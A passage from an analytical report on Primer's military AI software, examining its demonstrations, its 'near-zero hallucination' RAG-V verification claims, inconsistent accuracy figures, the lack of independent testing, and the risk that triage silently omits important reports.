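That is hard to reconcile with the plan Defense One described. Primer hoped the platform would eventually give each claim a kind of accuracy score, based on how credible its source was and what other sources said. Military users would train the platform on which sources to trust. A commander in a hurry would probably treat such a score as a truth detector, though strictly it isn't one. The score would also reflect the users' biases about sources. Primer seems to have kept the idea in some form, because Moriarty told Demarest in 2023 that Command found conflicting information and scored it.

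By 2022 Primer was calling its software an "analytical force multiplier", a military term for something that lets the same people achieve more. An agency could instead use the time saved to cut staff. Primer made both pitches in *For artificial intelligence to be mission-critical, it must hallucinate less* (2024), a post it sponsored on Breaking Defense. Bohannon talked of tools that "augment a human", and his colleague Matthew Macnak promised that customers could process huge amounts of information "with fewer personnel".

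Mark Brunner, president of Primer Federal, also used the word "augment" when he told The Washington Times how analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) used the software. He said they added Primer's findings from public sources to their own cybersecurity signals. His claim is more specific than the general references to the intelligence community in Primer's datasheets, because he named an agency and a task. The NSA declined to comment.

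Primer's *One environment for mission analysis* describes the current division of labour, in which the software does the "heavy lifting of retrieval and synthesis" and people do the interpretation and judgement. At a special operations conference in May 2026, Primer promised "more defensible outputs", meaning conclusions that an analyst can trace to a source when someone challenges them.

The software mostly assists analysts, but it also directs them to some extent. It chooses which reports they see first, and Delta now suggests follow-up questions as well. An analyst can overrule a bad summary after reading the source, but correcting the omission of a report from the results is much harder because the analyst may never know about it.

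### Two demonstrations

#### News about Nagorno-Karabakh

In October 2020 Primer used technology it was developing for SOCOM to analyse news coverage of Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan had gone to war the month before. Knight (2020) reported the results in the WIRED article *The AI Company Helping the Pentagon Assess Disinfo Campaigns*.

The system took in more than 3,000 public documents, found 985 incidents and reduced those to 13 key events. It also compared media coverage across countries. Russian outlets had portrayed Azerbaijan and its ally Turkey as the aggressors since July, and by mid-August they were running more and more stories about a Turkish troop build-up that other sources didn't mention. The Batch says the troops were going to Azerbaijan, while WIRED says Armenia, which makes little sense for an ally of Azerbaijan.

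The analysis took about ten minutes, compared with several hours for a person. This comparison may understate the software's speed, because someone who got through 3,000 documents in six hours would have about seven seconds for each, enough to skim a headline.

WIRED gave no error rate for the analysis, and nobody appears to have checked whether the 13 events were the right ones. A story that appears only in Russian media may be propaganda, but it may also be true. Primer also produced the analysis for WIRED after the war had started, when it was obvious which region to look at. Finding the same pattern in August, among all the world's other disputes, would have been a much harder test.

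Martijn Rasser, a former CIA analyst then at the Center for a New American Security, examined the report and thought the technology appeared cutting-edge. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called it "impressive tech", though "not mind-blowing". SOCOM declined to comment. Defense One, which saw a demonstration on the same conflict, was less impressed and wrote that the system gave much the same information as a newspaper story.

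#### Russian military radio

Primer's *A New Era of Warfare* (2022) describes the company's second demonstration, in which it processed unencrypted radio traffic from Russian troops in Ukraine. The company downloaded recordings from public radio receivers on the internet, reduced the noise and removed music and speech in languages other than Russian. Its software transcribed the rest and translated it into English, and people reviewed the output for problems. Five more models then identified topics, summarised conversations, flagged orders, found mentions of weapons and picked out names.

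In an afternoon, Primer found Russian forces reporting heavy fire, tank losses and orders to retreat. One exchange was between two soldiers who were lost.

Primer reported several faults. The summariser had trouble with speakers who kept repeating their own names. The weapons model didn't recognise "Helis" as helicopters. The location model hadn't been trained on map coordinates, which artillery units use all the time. Primer said customers could fix such faults by correcting the output and retraining the models.

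These admissions are useful, but Primer didn't say how many hours of audio it had processed or how often the transcripts were wrong. The post also doesn't describe any check of the reported retreat against other evidence. The missed coordinates are the most worrying fault, because a commander who learns that artillery is about to fire needs to know where.

### The "near-zero hallucination" claim

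On 14 October 2024 Primer (2024) announced that its platform had achieved "near-zero hallucination rates". A hallucination is a statement by a language model that its sources don't support. The company claimed 99.9% accuracy and said its fact-checking system, RAG-V, caught over 99% of errors before they reached users.

The "RAG" in Primer's RAG-V stands for retrieval-augmented generation, a common method in which software finds relevant documents and instructs a language model to answer only from them. Models don't always stick to those documents. Primer added a verification step, the "V".

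Primer's *RAG-V* (2024) illustrates the check with a question about whether British special forces were operating in Ukraine. The software splits a two-sentence answer into four claims. For each claim, it gives a language model the question, the answer, the claim and the cited sources, and the model returns a yes or no on whether the sources support the claim, with an explanation. Running the four checks at the same time takes about 4 seconds instead of 40.

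If a claim fails, the model rewrites only the faulty sentence and the whole answer goes through the check again. In an example from Primer's *The art of error correction with RAG-V* (2024), the first draft described Ukrainian forces helping a British operation, but in the source British forces were helping a Ukrainian one. Most errors need one rewrite, and Primer had seen none that needed more than six. In July, Primer (2024) said the software shows the user any error it can't correct.

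The check also rejects statements that go beyond the sources but may be true, which Primer calls "soft fails". Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) gives the example of an answer that identifies the SBS as Ukraine's special forces. Primer wrote that the model had inferred this correctly and that the source merely didn't spell it out, but the SBS is Britain's Special Boat Service. This may be the one factual inconsistency that Primer says in a footnote it planted for readers to find, but the example supports a strict check even if the error was deliberate.

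Bohannon wrote in *A foundation for trustworthy AI in Army intelligence and operations* that the aim of this kind of check is to establish whether the cited sources support a claim, not "capital-T Truth." In Defense News' *PrimerAI introduces near-zero hallucination update to AI platform* (2024), Moriarty gave the hypothetical example of a model that credited an adversary with five times its real number of aircraft carriers. RAG-V should catch that error if the model made the number up, but the claim would pass if the number came from a bad report. Language models also do the checking, so they could misread a military abbreviation in the same way as the model that wrote the claim.

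#### What the percentages mean

Suppose an answer-writing model produces 1,000 statements and 10% of them are wrong. If the check catches 99 of the 100 errors and the software corrects all 99, one statement in 1,000 is still wrong, which is the 0.1% in Bohannon's paper. But Primer has given other figures, including 0.3% in *RAG-Verification*, an undated data sheet.

| Where the figure appears | Errors without the check | Errors with it | Share of errors removed |
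|---|---|---|---|
| Primer, press release | Up to 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Bohannon | About 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Defense News, interview with Moriarty | 10% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Primer, data sheet | 9% | 0.3% | About 97% |
| Primer, blog post | 5–10% | Half as many | 50% |

The smaller differences could have an innocent explanation, such as tests on different models. The last row is much harder to reconcile with the rest, because halving a 10% error rate leaves 50 wrong statements in every 1,000 instead of one. The post is dated 2024, but Primer may have changed the wording later.

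In a note above the press release, Primer says it now emphasises transparency and traceability over "specific hallucination reduction percentages". The percentages are still in the release, and an undated Primer datasheet still includes the claim that the check catches over 99% of errors.

It is also unclear whether Primer was counting errors per response or per claim. The sponsored post refers to errors in one of every ten responses, while the check works on individual claims. If 0.1% is the rate per claim and errors are independent, a report with 20 claims has about a 2% chance of containing at least one error. At 0.3% the chance is nearly 6%, and at 5% it is 64%.

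#### Who did the testing

Primer tested the checker on its own set of errors, which its staff had selected or written by hand. A checker may do better on those than on the errors models make in real use. In *RAG-V* (2024), published that August, Primer promised a paper on the work, but none seems to have appeared. Primer's descriptions of the test don't give the number of questions, the kinds of documents or how often the checker rejected a correct statement. Defense News saw the system in use, but in a demonstration run by a Primer product manager.

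*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test of a different checker on 2,700 responses that people had already marked for errors. The checker flagged 916 responses, of which 740 contained errors and 176 did not. It missed another 203 faulty responses, so it caught 78.5% of those with errors. Primer's checker may well be better, since this one used a small and fairly old model, but Primer has not published how often its checker flags correct responses or misses faulty ones.

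Primer's material on RAG-V cites no tests by a government body or an independent laboratory. An agency may have run one without publishing it. Primer's page for Delta cites outside audits, but they cover information security, not the accuracy of summaries.

### Testimonials

Most of the praise in Primer's brochures comes from people with ties to the company. Primer's 2022 capabilities statement quotes Tony Thomas and Dash Jamieson, who were already advisers to the company. It also quotes a partner at J2 Ventures, a venture capital firm, who called Primer "undoubtedly best in class".

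The most interesting endorsement is from an unnamed NATO data scientist, who said that without Primer's tools it would have been "impossible" to understand the information environment at a critical time. The data scientist sounds like someone who had used the software for real work, but the quotation doesn't include a date, task or result, and an anonymous testimonial that the seller chose is weak evidence.

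Anomali, a cybersecurity company and commercial customer with early access to the NLP Engines, said the software cut one task from 15 hours a week to two, according to Freethink's *New AI “engines” can read and understand on multiple levels*. The article doesn't establish whether the work was as good as before.

### Errors that a fact-check can't find

Primer answers remaining doubts by saying that a person stays involved. Its *From data to decision* promises a "human-in-the-loop" and a link from every statement to its source. Delta also flags gaps and contradictions. These features make it much easier to catch a bad summary. But at 30 seconds a link, checking a report with 100 statements would take 50 minutes, and Bohannon himself called having to check everything a "deal breaker". In practice, analysts would probably check only the statements that mattered most.

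Triage means sorting incoming reports so that analysts read the most relevant first. The main risk is that the software never shows them a relevant report, and source links do not help with that.

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive and 50 of them are important. The software passes on 200, including 45 of the important ones. It has found 90% of the important reports and cut the reading by 98%, an excellent result compared with picking 200 at random, which would find only one important report on average. But the other five important reports are among the 9,800 that nobody may ever read. Even if the software summarised the 200 without hallucinating, those five would still be missing, and RAG-V couldn't detect them because it compares a summary with the sources it cites.

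Spot checks wouldn't reliably find them either. An analyst who read 1,000 of the rejected reports at random would have a 58% chance of finding none of the five. The dependable method is to have people read an entire test collection and mark what matters, then measure what share of it the software finds. Primer says Delta will spare analysts hours of "searching and triaging", so buyers would need this figure most, but the company doesn't appear to have published one.
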